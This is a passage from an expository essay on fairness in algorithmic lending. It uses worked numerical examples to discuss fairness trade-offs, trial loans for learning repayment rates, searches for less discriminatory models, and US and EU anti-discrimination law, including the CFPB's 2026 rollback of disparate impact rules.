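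On this view, Lee and Floridi chose the wrong indicators. Total loan value could rise and denials of Black applicants could fall while many Black borrowers took on loans they couldn't repay. A better indicator would be the net effect of all the loans on Black applicants.

Buijsman discusses a mortgage study by Leying Zou and Warut Khern-am nuai in which a fairness method raised the number of Black applicants approved from 4,722 to 12,494. Their average loan fell from about $258,000 to $164,000, though their total borrowing grew from about $1.2 billion to $2.0 billion. The model also approved people labelled bad risks in the data at more than four times the earlier rate. Buijsman thinks this probably left Black applicants worse off overall, but that depends on what "bad risk" meant in the data. If it meant only that a past lender had refused the application, as in Lee and Floridi's study,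 many of these people might have repaid.

Buijsman also recommends tracking the fairness measure with the greatest effect on welfare. For loans, that is the share of would-be defaulters approved in each group, because default does so much damage. For lung cancer tests, Buijsman expects missed cases to matter more. Lenders and hospitals would therefore track different measures under the same principle, rather than each picking its own values.

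But equalizing the share of would-be defaulters approved in each group is different from keeping that share low. With a single 80% cutoff, the lender in the two-group example approves 71.4% of group A's would-be defaulters and 33.3% of group B's. To equalize the shares without refusing anyone in group A, it would have to approve about 229 more people from group B's bottom band, of whom about 69 would default. Someone who follows the difference principle should compare the total effects on the worst-off people and ignore whether the shares match.

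Buijsman's approach gives firmer guidance than Key Ethics Indicators do, but only to people who accept Rawls's theory. Buijsman also admits that lenders often won't know how their decisions affect the worst-off, and encourages others to work out what different theories would recommend.

### What the trade-offs leave out

Fazelpour worries instead that people treat a conflict between two numbers as a conflict between two values. Many models may predict about equally well and still differ in how they treat groups. A fairness requirement reduces accuracy only if none of the most accurate models satisfies it. Lee and Floridi found that the decision tree and logistic regression each had an advantage, but they tried only five algorithms, and a sixth might have beaten both.

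The numbers may also measure the wrong thing. When a model predicts past approvals instead of repayment, lower accuracy may be an improvement. Fazelpour therefore suggests treating an apparent trade-off as a reason to check how developers chose the target and collected the data.

People often make the final decision with a model's help, so the model that is most accurate on its own may not lead to the best decisions. Suppose one model makes 10 mistakes in 100 applications, all of a kind that loan officers can't spot. Another makes 15 mistakes, but 12 concern applicants with thin credit records, and the officers catch those by asking for rent receipts. The officers make 10 wrong decisions with the first model and 3 with the second, even though the first is more accurate on its own.

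Lee and Floridi note that a lender that suspects it is overestimating Black applicants' risk could lend to more of them. Its measured accuracy might fall at first, but their repayment records would give it better data for later decisions.

Fazelpour doesn't claim that value conflicts disappear once people look more widely. With its current records, the lender in the two-group example will lose money on group B's bottom band whichever algorithm it uses. But a lender that starts with the sixth step, choosing among finished models, may never think of collecting better records.

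### Does the lender have to be the one who chooses?

A lender that applies one cutoff and never discusses fairness still keeps every inequality that the cutoff produces. In that sense Lee, Floridi and Singh are right that there is no neutral option. But their premises show only that somebody, not necessarily the lender, has to judge which inequalities are acceptable in each use.

A legislature or regulator could write separate rules for mortgages, car loans and credit cards. Governments already make some of these choices. For example, the seven-year rule means that American lenders that rely on credit reports don't decide for themselves whether many old defaults should still count. Lee and Floridi acknowledge that their study assumed the lender alone picks the algorithm, and that customers and regulators may limit the lender's choice in practice.

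An early version of the argument gives policymakers part of the job of deciding what is acceptable. In *Context-conscious fairness in using machine learning to make decisions*, Lee (2019) worries about lenders judging people by their internet browsing or location. Such data may predict default, but applicants can't tell how to improve their chances. Lee suggests that for essential products such as mortgages and current accounts, policymakers may need to require every variable in the model to have a strong logical connection to the outcome. Premium credit cards might need less scrutiny. These rules would vary by use, as the argument requires, without depending on each lender's values.

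Unlike a regulator, lenders know their costs, what their records contain and which models they could build, so they are well placed to carry out most of the six steps. But the lender's own profit is at stake in the final choice, and Binns questions whether decision-makers always have a legitimate claim to make such choices for other people. A regulator could leave the calculations to lenders and still set rules for the final choice. If two lenders had similar applicants, but one reported that it would give up $500 for an extra loan in group B and the other $50, the regulator could ask them to justify the difference or require both to use the same figure.

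## How far can learning about an inequality's effects settle whether to correct it?

Two lenders with similar applicants may put different values on an extra loan in group B because they expect different results. One may expect the new borrowers to repay and keep their jobs, while the other expects many to default. But they may also expect the same results and disagree about how much those results matter. Better evidence can help with a disagreement about what extra loans do, but it is much less obvious that it can help with one about what the results are worth.

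In earlier work with Floridi and Singh, Lee argued that decision-makers must define acceptable inequality for themselves. In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) suggest that evidence can narrow the choice. They list six kinds of uncertainty that affect systems such as a lender's model. One is "desired state uncertainty", which means not knowing how much of the existing inequality is undesirable and needs correcting. They accept that this is partly a subjective judgement without a single answer, but they think people can reduce the uncertainty by better understanding how inequalities affect the decision-maker's main objectives. They therefore class it as epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge, unlike uncertainty about the next toss of a fair coin.

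The paper asserts this without testing it, and it seems only partly right. More data will reduce a lender's uncertainty about whether extra loans help people keep their jobs, but it won't help in the same way if the lender is unsure how many defaults are worth risking to save one job. Lee and colleagues themselves recommend collecting more data when a dataset is unrepresentative, but talking with stakeholders when the desired state is uncertain.

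### When a repayment rate ends the argument

Suppose a decision-maker would give up w dollars for each extra borrower who repays. If the borrower's chance of repaying is p, an extra loan costs the lender $4,000 − $5,000p on average and adds p repaid loans. The loan is worth making if w is at least $4,000/p − $5,000.

| Chance of repaying | Average loss per extra loan | Loss per extra repaid loan |
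|---|---|---|
| 60% | $1,000 | $1,667 |
| 70% | $500 | $714 |
| 75% | $250 | $333 |
| 79% | $50 | $63 |
| 85% | None ($250 profit) | None |

Three managers might value an extra repaid loan at $0, $500 and $1,000. If they learn that 85% of the applicants repay, all three will approve them, and if 60% repay, all three will refuse. At 70%, only the manager who chose $1,000 will approve. So learning the repayment rate may end their argument without changing what any of them cares about, but at some rates their values will still lead to different decisions.

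At 85%, the lender isn't correcting a risk-based inequality at all. It has found out that it was overestimating the risk.

### Paying to find out

Suppose the lender doesn't know that 70% of group B's 400 weakest applicants repay. It thinks the rate is either 60% or 85%, and considers the two equally likely. The average is 72.5%, so the lender would expect to lose $375 a loan, or $150,000 in total, by lending to all 400. A lender interested only in profit would refuse them all and never learn whether it was right.

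The lender could instead choose 100 of the 400 applicants by lottery and see how many repay. This trial would lose $100,000 if the repayment rate is 60% and earn $25,000 if it is 85%, an average loss of $37,500. The two rates are so far apart that the lender would mistake one for the other less than one time in 200. If the rate turns out to be 85%, the lender can approve the other 300 applicants and earn $75,000. Because the chance of this is even, the expected gain is $37,500, which offsets the trial's average loss. Each later cohort of 400 similar applicants adds an expected $50,000, because the lender either earns $100,000 from them or knows to refuse them.

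The later cohorts matter most in practice. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) point out in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that it can take years to find out whether borrowers repay. By then the other 300 will probably have gone elsewhere, and without them the trial needs one later cohort to break even.

A smaller trial costs less but gives the wrong answer more often. Suppose the lender makes 20 loans, at an average cost of $7,500, and continues only if at least 16 borrowers repay. It will wrongly stop about one time in six if the repayment rate is 85%, and wrongly continue about one time in twenty if the rate is 60%. Even so, the smaller trial gains about $22,000 on the first 400 applicants if they are all still available, while the larger one only breaks even. If the lender never revisits its decision, the larger trial is better when the lender expects two or more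 later cohorts.

Whether a trial is worth running also depends on the decision-maker's values. Someone who would give up $2,000 for an extra repaid loan should lend at either rate, so the trial's result couldn't change their decision.

### What refused applicants would have done

A lender can also use trial loans to learn how fair its decisions are. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that a lender can find no gap among the people it approved when there is a large gap among all applicants. The extreme case is the equal opportunity measure, which compares the share of applicants who would repay that are approved in each group. A lender that looks only at its borrowers will find a share of 100% in both groups, because all of them were approved. In the two-group example, the true shares are 92.2% and 65.9%.

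The lender could use a model to estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid, but errors in that estimate matter more for the group it refuses more often. Suppose the model estimates that 60% of refused applicants in each group would have repaid, when the true figure is 70%. The lender then underestimates overall repayment by 1 percentage point in group A, where it refuses 10% of applicants, and by 4 points in group B, where it refuses 40%. This makes group B look riskier compared with group A, because the gap in risk appears to be 10.5 points instead of 7.5. The lender also looks fairer on the equal opportunity measure, where the gap appears to be 24.0 points instead of 26.3, because it undercounts the refused applicants who would have repaid.

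Valdrighi and colleagues designed a learning method that encourages a lender to make some loans it would otherwise refuse, in order to improve the lender's predictions. In simulations based partly on real data, the method was about as fair and profitable as one with access to every outcome.

### What does a trial owe its borrowers?

The lender gains knowledge from a trial, but the borrowers take on much of the risk. If the repayment rate is 60%, 40 of the 100 will default, and their average credit score as a group would fall by 15 points in the simple scoring model that Liu and colleagues used. If the rate is 85%, it would rise by 41 points. Averaged over the two possibilities, the borrowers gain 13 points, so the trial is a reasonable but risky bet for them.

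The lender should at least tell these borrowers that they fall below its usual standard and that it is testing whether the standard is right. It should also lend in batches so that it can stop early. If only 15 of the first 25 borrowers repay, the chance that the rate is 85% drops to about 1%. The lender could then stop before lending to another 75 people, about 30 of whom would have defaulted. Smaller loans would also do less damage, although people who can repay $1,000 may not be able to repay $10,000. The lender could also budget for some debt relief for trial borrowers as a research cost, if this wouldn't change how many of them try to repay.

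Lee and colleagues warn that random decisions carry legal risks and may seem unfair to customers, since two people with identical records can get different answers. They quote Niki Kilbertus and others, who wrote earlier that "not all exploring policies may be (equally) acceptable to society". Kilbertus and colleagues' approach avoids the worst of these problems by approving everyone the model predicts will be profitable and using chance only for the rest. Such a trial takes no loans away from people who would ordinarily get them. It can also draw from everyone in the band, which avoids the disparate treatment of limiting it to group B.

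A stricter principle is that a lender should never favour a worse applicant over a better one, even while it is still learning who is better. *Fairness in Learning* (2016) gives a method that follows this rule. It proves that the upper limit on the method's losses while it learns grows with the cube of the number of options, here the types of applicant, and that no method that follows the rule can avoid this. Doubling the number of types could multiply the losses by eight.

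### Learning while deciding

A lender can act on what a trial has shown so far before the trial ends. With a method called Thompson sampling, it picks one of the plausible repayment rates at random for each applicant, according to how likely each rate is, and acts as though that rate were true. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 60% or 85%, and the lender approves an applicant only when it picks 85%. It then approves about half the first applicants. If nine of the first ten borrowers repay, the chance that the rate is 85% rises to about 90%, and the lender approves about nine applicants in ten. If only six repay, the chance falls to 14%, and it approves about one in seven.

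Another method is to lend based on an optimistic estimate. In a version that Lee and colleagues describe, the lender adds the margin of error to an applicant's estimated chance of repaying and approves anyone whose total clears the cutoff. Suppose two applicants each have an estimated chance of 75%, but one has a long credit record and a margin of 3 points, while the other has a thin record and a margin of 8. The lender approves only the applicant with the thin record, who reaches 83%. It expects to lose $250 on either loan but will learn more from lending to this applicant.

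Lee and colleagues tested several approaches on simulated applicants over ten quarters. Different ways of choosing trial borrowers produced very similar results. A model that also included estimated gains and losses on refused applicants did better. When the repayment data were biased, it narrowed the gaps between groups with little or no loss of profit.

However, someone has to decide how much weight to give refused applicants. The paper's definition of a lender's utility counts refusing someone who would have repaid as a loss equal to a default, and refusing someone who would have defaulted as a gain equal to a repaid loan. If p is the chance of repayment, g the gain on a repaid loan and l the loss on a default, approval is worth pg − (1 − p)l and refusal is worth (1 − p)g − pl. The difference is (2p − 1)(g + l), so the lender should approve anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying,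 whatever the values of g and l. In the two-group example, it would approve everybody and earn $250,000 less. The simulations used a different formula for refused applicants. A lender might have good reasons to give that much weight to people it wrongly refuses, but it can't find those reasons in repayment records.

*Bayesian fairness* (2017) makes this kind of choice explicit. The decision-maker tries to maximize the total over time of (1 − λ)U − λF, where U is its utility, F measures unfairness and λ sets the balance between them. The lender learns more about who repays with each loan, but this doesn't change λ, which somebody has to choose.

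Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Be Fair*, first ask people about their preferences and then learn how best to satisfy them. Their example is free rides to court rather than loans. They asked 297 Americans to choose among five ways to divide a $50,000 budget between 5,000 Black and 5,000 White clients. The Black clients lived farther from the court on average, so their rides cost more, and equal spending meant more people would miss court dates. Most respondents were willing to accept some missed dates to spend more on Black clients. Preferences varied widely among both Democrats and Republicans, but the parties' averages were similar.

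The researchers then used records from a public defender's office in California to simulate how an agency could learn which clients benefit from a ride or a transit voucher. Thompson sampling and an optimistic method both outperformed random assignment during the learning period and found better policies by the end.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also calculated how much data would be enough to find a nearly ideal policy. The amount was the same with or without a preference for equal spending, because an agency knows how it divides its money even if it doesn't know who will turn up in court. The result should also apply to a lender that prefers equal approval rates, since it can count its approvals, but not to the equal opportunity measure, which depends on whether refused applicants would have repaid.

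The method takes people's preferences as given. An early version of *Learning to Be Fair* (2021) acknowledges that working out those preferences is itself complex, and that people may be unwilling to say how much they would sacrifice for demographic parity. It suggests asking people to choose between pairs of realistic scenarios and inferring their preferences from their choices. Such surveys can reduce uncertainty about what people value, but they can't show whether people are right to value it. When respondents disagree, somebody still has to decide whose answer to use.

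### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender can also learn from the records it already has, whether or not the law requires it to. Equally accurate models can treat groups differently, so the lender can look for one with a smaller gap in approval rates. Laufer and colleagues call a model a less discriminatory algorithm if its projected accuracy is at least as high as the current model's and its projected gap is significantly smaller.

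Laufer and colleagues say "projected" because it is too easy to do well on existing data. Suppose a rule approves exactly those people in the lender's old records who repaid, and approves every new applicant. It has perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap on the new data, but no lender could use it. Developers usually guard against this by testing a model on data they have set aside. A court comparing a rejected applicant's proposed model with the lender's has no such data, so they think it must also judge whether the proposal is reasonable, for instance by asking whether it is much more complex than the lender's model.

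There is also a mathematical limit, because even perfect predictions leave a gap of 7.5 points in the two-group example. A lender that knew exactly who would repay would earn $1,715,000. It could close the gap by refusing 75 repayers in group A and still earn $1,640,000. Laufer and colleagues' reasoning implies that any lender earning less than $1,640,000 has some set of decisions available that leaves no gap and is at least as profitable. The lender in the example earns only $825,000, so in principle it could close the gap without losing profit.

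But to find those decisions, the lender would have to know who will repay. If it knows only each applicant's band, no search will find a model that closes the gap for less than $75,000, the cost of refusing group A's middle band. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no usable model that makes the better decisions. A search is more promising when the lender's current model makes poor use of the lender's records.

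They also prove that finding the model with the smallest possible gap can take an impractical amount of computing. But they show that a firm with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a model with a gap very close to the smallest, so the difficulty is a weak excuse for not searching.

To test a simple search, the researchers trained many versions of the same model on random resamples of the data or with different random settings, compared up to 100 at a time, and kept the one with the smallest gap. On data about who earns more than $50,000 a year, the search reduced the gap on fresh data by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points. The model's usefulness to the firm improved slightly in some cases and fell in others. On a smaller set of German credit data, where the gap was already small, they found no significant improvement. A firm that searches in good faith will also sometimes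 reject a model that turns out to be fairer. With random forests on the income data, the version the researchers picked had the smallest gap on fresh data less than 40% of the time.

Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose searching across different types of model before refining any one. Most of them work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights organisation. They repeated Lee and Floridi's comparison of five algorithms using mortgage applications from 2021. Random forest was the most accurate, at just over 67%. It had the largest gap between Black and White applicants on one fairness measure (24 percentage points, against 5 for nearest neighbours) and the smallest on another (3 points, against 19).

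Without race in the data, random forest also had the highest expected loan value, but it denied more Black applicants than naive Bayes did. In Lee and Floridi's data from 2011, random forest had done better than naive Bayes on both measures. A lender that thought the earlier comparison settled the matter would have faced a trade-off ten years later. Both studies are limited by data that don't show who repaid. Samad and colleagues conclude that no algorithm is fairest everywhere and that the choice depends on the decision-maker's goals.

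### When the facts are in

Suppose the lender has done all this and knows that 70% of borrowers in group B's bottom band repay, and that no model can use its records to separate the good risks in the band from the bad ones. The 300 extra loans needed to equalize approval rates will still cost it $150,000, or about $714 for each loan repaid. More repayment data will not show whether equal approval rates are worth that cost.

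Data on what happens to borrowers can also help settle the question. Suppose researchers find that borrowers who repay gain an average of $1,200 from the loan and those who default lose an average of $900. The 300 new borrowers then gain $171,000 altogether, which is $21,000 more than the lender loses. People who accept these figures can still disagree about whether the loans should be made. Someone who counts every dollar equally should favour lending. Someone who gives a defaulter's losses 1.3 times the weight of other people's gains and losses should oppose it. Others may think that the lender's other customers shouldn't have to pay, however large the benefits.

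Evidence can also change people's goals. A lender might want equal approval rates because it assumes that a mortgage leads to a secure home. If many of the new borrowers lose their homes, it may decide to track how many people still own their homes after five years. If it discovers that the people it refused got similar loans elsewhere, it may no longer think an extra approval is worth $714. Lee and colleagues are right about cases like these, in which people want something because of what they believe it will lead to. Someone who thinks that equality between groups matters in itself has less reason to change their goal in response to the same evidence. A lender may also change its goals for a worse reason. It may learn how much a goal would cost and then decide that it never cared much about it.

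Learning takes time, and a lender that doesn't want to change can always prolong it by asking for another study. Refusing people in the meantime also does harm. If group B's weakest applicants really repay at a rate of 85%, every cohort of 400 the lender refuses includes 340 people who would have repaid.

To guard against this, a lender could announce in advance which result would change its policy, and by what date. If it would give up $333 for an extra repaid loan, it should promise to keep lending if at least 75% of trial borrowers repay. If it would give up nothing, the threshold should be 80%. Outsiders could then work out how much the lender values an extra repaid loan and challenge that value before the results come in.

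## Which risk-based inequalities has the law ruled out?

A lender that thinks an extra repaid loan in group B is worth giving up $714 may not be able to act on that view lawfully. If group B is a racial minority, an American lender that lowers its cutoff for B alone commits disparate treatment. American and European law generally allow risk-based inequality, but legislatures and courts have ruled out some predictors of risk, however accurate, and made lenders justify some of the gaps that neutral rules produce. American law has also let lenders favour certain groups through special programs. In 2026 a new federal rule cut back this permission and lenders' duty to justify gaps.

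### Predictors that lenders must ignore

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covered only sex and marital status when Congress passed it in 1974. Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance in 1976, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's new rule and official explanation, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Congress made no general exception for accurate predictions, so a lender may not use race or sex to estimate risk even if doing so would make its estimates more accurate.

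In the two-group example, group membership adds no information to the bands, so the ban costs the lender nothing and leaves the 30-point approval gap unchanged. The ban matters when the groups differ within a band. Suppose a band holds 100 people from each group, and 84% of those from group A would repay but only 78% of those from group B. A lender that could consider group membership would approve the people from group A, refuse those from group B and expect to earn $20,000. A lender that can't consider it would approve all 200, because their average chance of repaying is 81%, and expect to earn $10,000. In this case the ban removes a risk-based inequality and reduces the lender's expected profit by $10,000.

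The ban can also backfire, as erasing default records did for some borrowers in Chile. If the figures were 82% and 76%, the average would be 79% and the lender would refuse all 200.

Congress was more lenient about age. A lender may use age in a statistically sound scoring system, but it may not count old age against an applicant. So the lender can lawfully refuse the hundred with a 78% chance of repaying if group B is people in their twenties, but not if group B is a racial minority. The predictions are equally good in both cases, so the distinction has to rest on something else, perhaps the history of racial exclusion or the fact that people in their twenties will get older.

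The best-known European ruling of this kind concerns insurance. A 2004 European Union directive told insurers to stop using sex to set premiums and benefits, but it let member states exempt insurers where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged the exemption, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down, with effect from 21 December 2012. The court reasoned that an exemption with no end date worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment for men and women. It did not find that the insurers' statistics were wrong.

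Suppose men's car insurance claims average €600 a year and women's €400. An insurer with 100 customers of each sex now has to charge everyone €500 to cover its claims, so women pay €100 more than their group costs. If 25 of the women give up driving because of the higher price, the break-even price rises to about €514. But the ruling only bans insurers from using sex itself to set prices, so men and women can still pay different amounts on average because of other predictors. For example, European Commission guidelines issued in December 2011 confirmed that insurers could still charge by engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars.

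The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive limits how long insurers can use a past cancer diagnosis to predict risk when they insure loans. Borrowers often take out insurance that will repay a loan if they die or fall ill, and a past cancer can make that insurance expensive or impossible to get. Member states must stop insurers from using the diagnosis for these policies once a set period has passed since treatment ended. Each state chooses the period, up to 15 years. States must apply the directive's rules from 20 November 2026.

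Some of the higher prices may reflect outdated fears about survival, in which case the rule corrects an error. Where survivors do have higher claims, other customers pay slightly more. If 100 survivors cost an insurer €300 each and 900 other customers cost €200 each, charging everyone €210 covers the total, so the other customers pay €10 more. Charging men and women the same price adds more to the lower-risk customers' bills because each sex makes up about half of the pool.

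### Gaps that a lender has to justify

A ban on predictors does not affect a lender that applies one neutral rule to everybody. Disparate impact law was meant to cover that lender. From 1977, Regulation B, the detailed rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, included an "effects test". The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the 2026 rule, reproduces the old wording in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. A practice with a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group could be unlawful unless it met a "legitimate business need that cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means.

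The separate-neighbourhoods version of the two-group example shows how much the last part of that wording matters. In that version, the lender sees only an applicant's neighbourhood and whether the applicant is in the top band.

| Method | Expected profit | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood averages outside the top band | $700,000 | 100% | 30% |
| All three bands, 80% cutoff | $825,000 | 90% | 60% |
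| The same, with records that split group B's bottom band | $925,000 | 90% | 80% |
| All three bands, plus 300 loans in group B's bottom band | $675,000 | 90% | 90% |

Someone suing over the first method must first show that a specific practice, the use of neighbourhood averages, causes the gap. When the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it held that a claim based on a statistical disparity fails if the plaintiff can't point to a policy that causes it. Here the plaintiff can easily do so, since using neighbourhood averages widens the gap from 30 points to 70.

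The lender then has to justify the practice. It can show that, outside the top band, people in group B's neighbourhood repay less often, and that lending to all of them would lose money. The difference in risk is real, and avoiding the loss is a legitimate business need.

The plaintiff can still win by showing that another method would meet the need with less harm. Sorting individual applicants into all three bands brings in $125,000 more than using averages and raises group B's approval rate to 60%. If the records needed to sort them cost less than $125,000, the lender has no good reason to keep using averages. Real differences in risk justify some gap in approval rates, but not the gap that averages produce.

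Suppose the plaintiff sues again over the 30-point gap that the bands leave. If someone can supply records that split group B's bottom band for less than $100,000, the same argument works and the gap falls to 10 points. If no such records exist, the plaintiff can only propose the 300 extra loans. Those loans would cost the lender $150,000, so they don't meet its need "as well", and the gap is lawful.

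The effects test therefore mostly required corrections that cost a lender little or nothing. Intermediate cases are harder. If the better records cost $110,000, the lender ends up $10,000 worse off and approves 200 more people in group B, at $50 each. It is unclear whether the word "reasonably" covers that cost. Much of the practical dispute is about whether a less discriminatory method exists, which is why lenders and their critics care about technical searches for alternative models.

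### The bureau's new reading of the Act

The rule that the CFPB published on 22 April 2026 removes the effects test from Regulation B. The Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) confirms that the rule takes effect on 21 July. On the bureau's reading, a neutral practice now violates the Equal Credit Opportunity Act only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. A lender that relies on neighbourhood averages would therefore not be liable unless someone could prove that intent.

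The bureau's main reason is the wording of the Act, which forbids lenders to "discriminate" against applicants "on the basis of" race, sex and so on. The Supreme Court has found disparate impact liability in statutes that also refer to results. For instance, employers may not "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status because of race, and the Fair Housing Act forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home for the same reason. The credit statute has no such phrase. The bureau argues that the Federal Reserve, which wrote the original Regulation B, relied entirely on congressional committee reports and never examined the statute's text.

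Opponents answer that those reports are unusually clear. In 1976 a Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices, and it named *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case that established disparate impact in employment law, as a guide. Opponents also cite the Act's section on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional, and infer that some violations are unintentional. The bureau replies that the section may refer only to degrees of intent, such as the difference between deliberate and reckless conduct.

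The Fair Housing Act's section on mortgage lending creates more trouble for the bureau. It has no phrase about results either, only a ban on discrimination "because of" race and other traits, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The bureau explains this by pointing to a nearby exemption for property appraisers, which would serve no purpose if the section covered only intentional discrimination. But the bureau concedes in a footnote that Congress added the exemption well after it first passed the section. If nearly the same words can cover disparate impact in a mortgage case, the lack of a phrase about results can't settle the meaning of the credit statute.

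The bureau's argument about precedent is stronger. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this Act allows disparate impact claims, though opponents describe 50 years of consistent interpretation. By the bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims under the Act, with little discussion of its text, and two others have assumed without deciding that such claims are possible. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the two decisions accepting them, on other grounds.

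The bureau also objects to the effects test on practical grounds. It fears that lenders worried about disparities will consider applicants' race when they write their policies, or will avoid new methods that might widen access to credit. It adds that liability could burden the developers and users of AI models. Consumer groups and state attorneys general reply that intent is hardest to prove when lenders use automated models. Often nobody intended to harm an applicant who was refused by a model, and if somebody did, the applicant usually can't prove it.

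About 64,500 people and organisations commented on the proposal, most of them against it, and the bureau adopted it unchanged. It maintained that "policy cannot override the law". It weighed costs and benefits but, according to the GAO, lacked the data to quantify lenders' savings. The bureau expected some borrowers to gain from lower prices or new products and others to face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit.

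The rule also affects people who never apply. Regulation B used to cover "acts or practices" that might discourage someone from applying, which could include keeping branches and advertising out of Black neighbourhoods. It now covers only words and images, and only if the lender knows or should know that they would lead a reasonable person to expect worse treatment because of a protected characteristic. The bureau thinks the old standard made lenders afraid to speak and to make ordinary decisions about where to open branches. The change makes approval rates less informative. If all 400 people in group B's bottom band stayed away because the lender had no branch near them, the lender would approve 100% of group B's applicants.

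### Programs that favour a disadvantaged group

In 1976 Congress exempted what became known as special purpose credit programs from the ban on disparate treatment. A lender in such a program may refuse applicants outside the group the program serves. The exemption covers programs authorised by law for economically disadvantaged people, programs run by non-profit organisations, and programs that for-profit lenders offer "to meet special social needs" under the regulator's standards.

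Until July 2026, those standards let a for-profit lender serve people who, under its customary standards, "probably would not receive such credit" or would get it on worse terms. The lender needed a written plan that identified the group and set out the procedures. Group B's bottom band, with a 70% chance of repaying, fits this description well, so the lender could have written a plan for its members, made 300 loans and accepted the $150,000 loss. The 100 people in group A with the same chance of repaying would have had no claim. This was the clearest permission in American credit law to correct a risk-based inequality by considering group membership.

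For-profit lenders made little use of it for decades. One consumer group told the bureau that regulators had never explained clearly what was legal. The bureau tried to do so in a 2020 advisory opinion. The journalist Spencer Lee (2026) reported in *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings* that the bureau withdrew the opinion in June 2026, saying it wanted to remove potentially confusing language.

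Under the new rule, for-profit lenders may not use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. They may still use religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance, but they need evidence that, without the program, that characteristic would keep each borrower from getting such credit. Evidence that the borrower would have paid more elsewhere is no longer enough.

The CFPB reasons that a program limited to one group discriminates against everyone outside it, and that this is justified only if the group's members need the program because of the characteristic that defines the group. It found no evidence of any credit market in which people can't get credit because of their race or sex, even if some lenders still break the law. If people are shut out for other reasons, it argues, a program can help them without selecting by race.

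This test excludes the people in group B whom the old one covered. The lender refuses them because they have a 70% chance of repaying, not because they belong to group B. If it refused them for belonging to group B, it would be breaking the law, and the remedy would be to stop doing so. Consumer groups complained that lenders would have to attest to their own illegal discrimination to offer a program. The bureau's position makes sense if the Act exists only to make lenders judge individuals without regard to group. It is harder to reconcile with Congress's decision to write the exception into the Act.

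Critics also noticed that the bureau treated legislative history inconsistently. It gave little weight to committee reports on disparate impact, but based its strict test for programs partly on a 1976 statement by congressional negotiators that without an exemption some consumers "would effectively be denied credit". As a compromise, one industry group suggested that lenders document barriers to credit when designing a program, report its results and review every three years whether it was still needed, but the bureau kept its prohibition.

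A for-profit lender can still help much of group B by choosing borrowers by neighbourhood instead of race. Suppose one neighbourhood contains 300 of the 400 people in group B's bottom band and 25 of the 100 in group A's. A program open to everyone there would make 325 extra loans at a cost of $162,500, only $12,500 more than 300 loans restricted to group B. Approval rates would be 92.5% for group A and 90% for group B. The bureau confirms that programs based on place or income need no special exemption if they are open to applicants of every race and the criteria are not proxies or pretexts. But it forbids proxies intended to advantage people as well as those intended to disadvantage them. A lender that picked the neighbourhood because group B lives there could therefore face legal trouble, while one that picked it because incomes are low probably would not, even if both made the same 325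 loans.

### The lawsuits against the rule

Four organisations sued the bureau in the federal district court in Washington on 27 May 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as two non-profits, the Alliance and Rise Economy, and two consultancies, BLDS and SolasAI. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they argue that the rule is arbitrary, violates the Act and exceeds the bureau's powers, and that the bureau skipped required procedures. They also argue that the rule is invalid because Russell Vought, the acting director, did not lawfully hold the post.

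The NCLC reports that the plaintiffs object on procedural grounds to the cost-benefit analysis, to a comment period of only 32 days and to the bureau's failure to convene a panel of small businesses before it proposed the rule. If they win on those grounds, the court could strike down the rule without deciding whether the Act covers disparate impact, and the bureau could try again.

The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on schedule. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor reports that both sides have agreed to file cross-motions for summary judgment, in which each asks Judge Beryl Howell to decide the case without a trial.

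The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. They challenge all three changes: the end of the effects test, the narrower ban on discouraging applicants and the limits on special purpose credit programs. The National Consumer Law Center is one of their two legal representatives, so its commentary on the rule comes from one side of the case.

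Even if the rule survives both suits, courts can still reject the bureau's reading of the Act. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that courts must decide for themselves what a statute means and need not defer to an agency. A borrower can therefore still bring a disparate impact claim under the Act, but no longer has a regulation to rely on.

### Where disparate impact claims survive

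A lender's legal exposure now depends a good deal on what the loan is for. The Fair Housing Act covers loans to buy, build, repair or improve a home, and loans secured on one. If the applicants in the two-group example want $10,000 for a new roof, they can challenge the use of neighbourhood averages under the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling. The Act wouldn't cover a $10,000 car loan, although their risk would be no different, so they would need a favourable court decision under the credit statute or a state law.

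In January 2026, the housing department proposed repealing its regulation on disparate impact. Repeal would remove official guidance on how to prove a claim, but an agency can't overturn the Supreme Court's interpretation of the statute, though Congress could by amending it.

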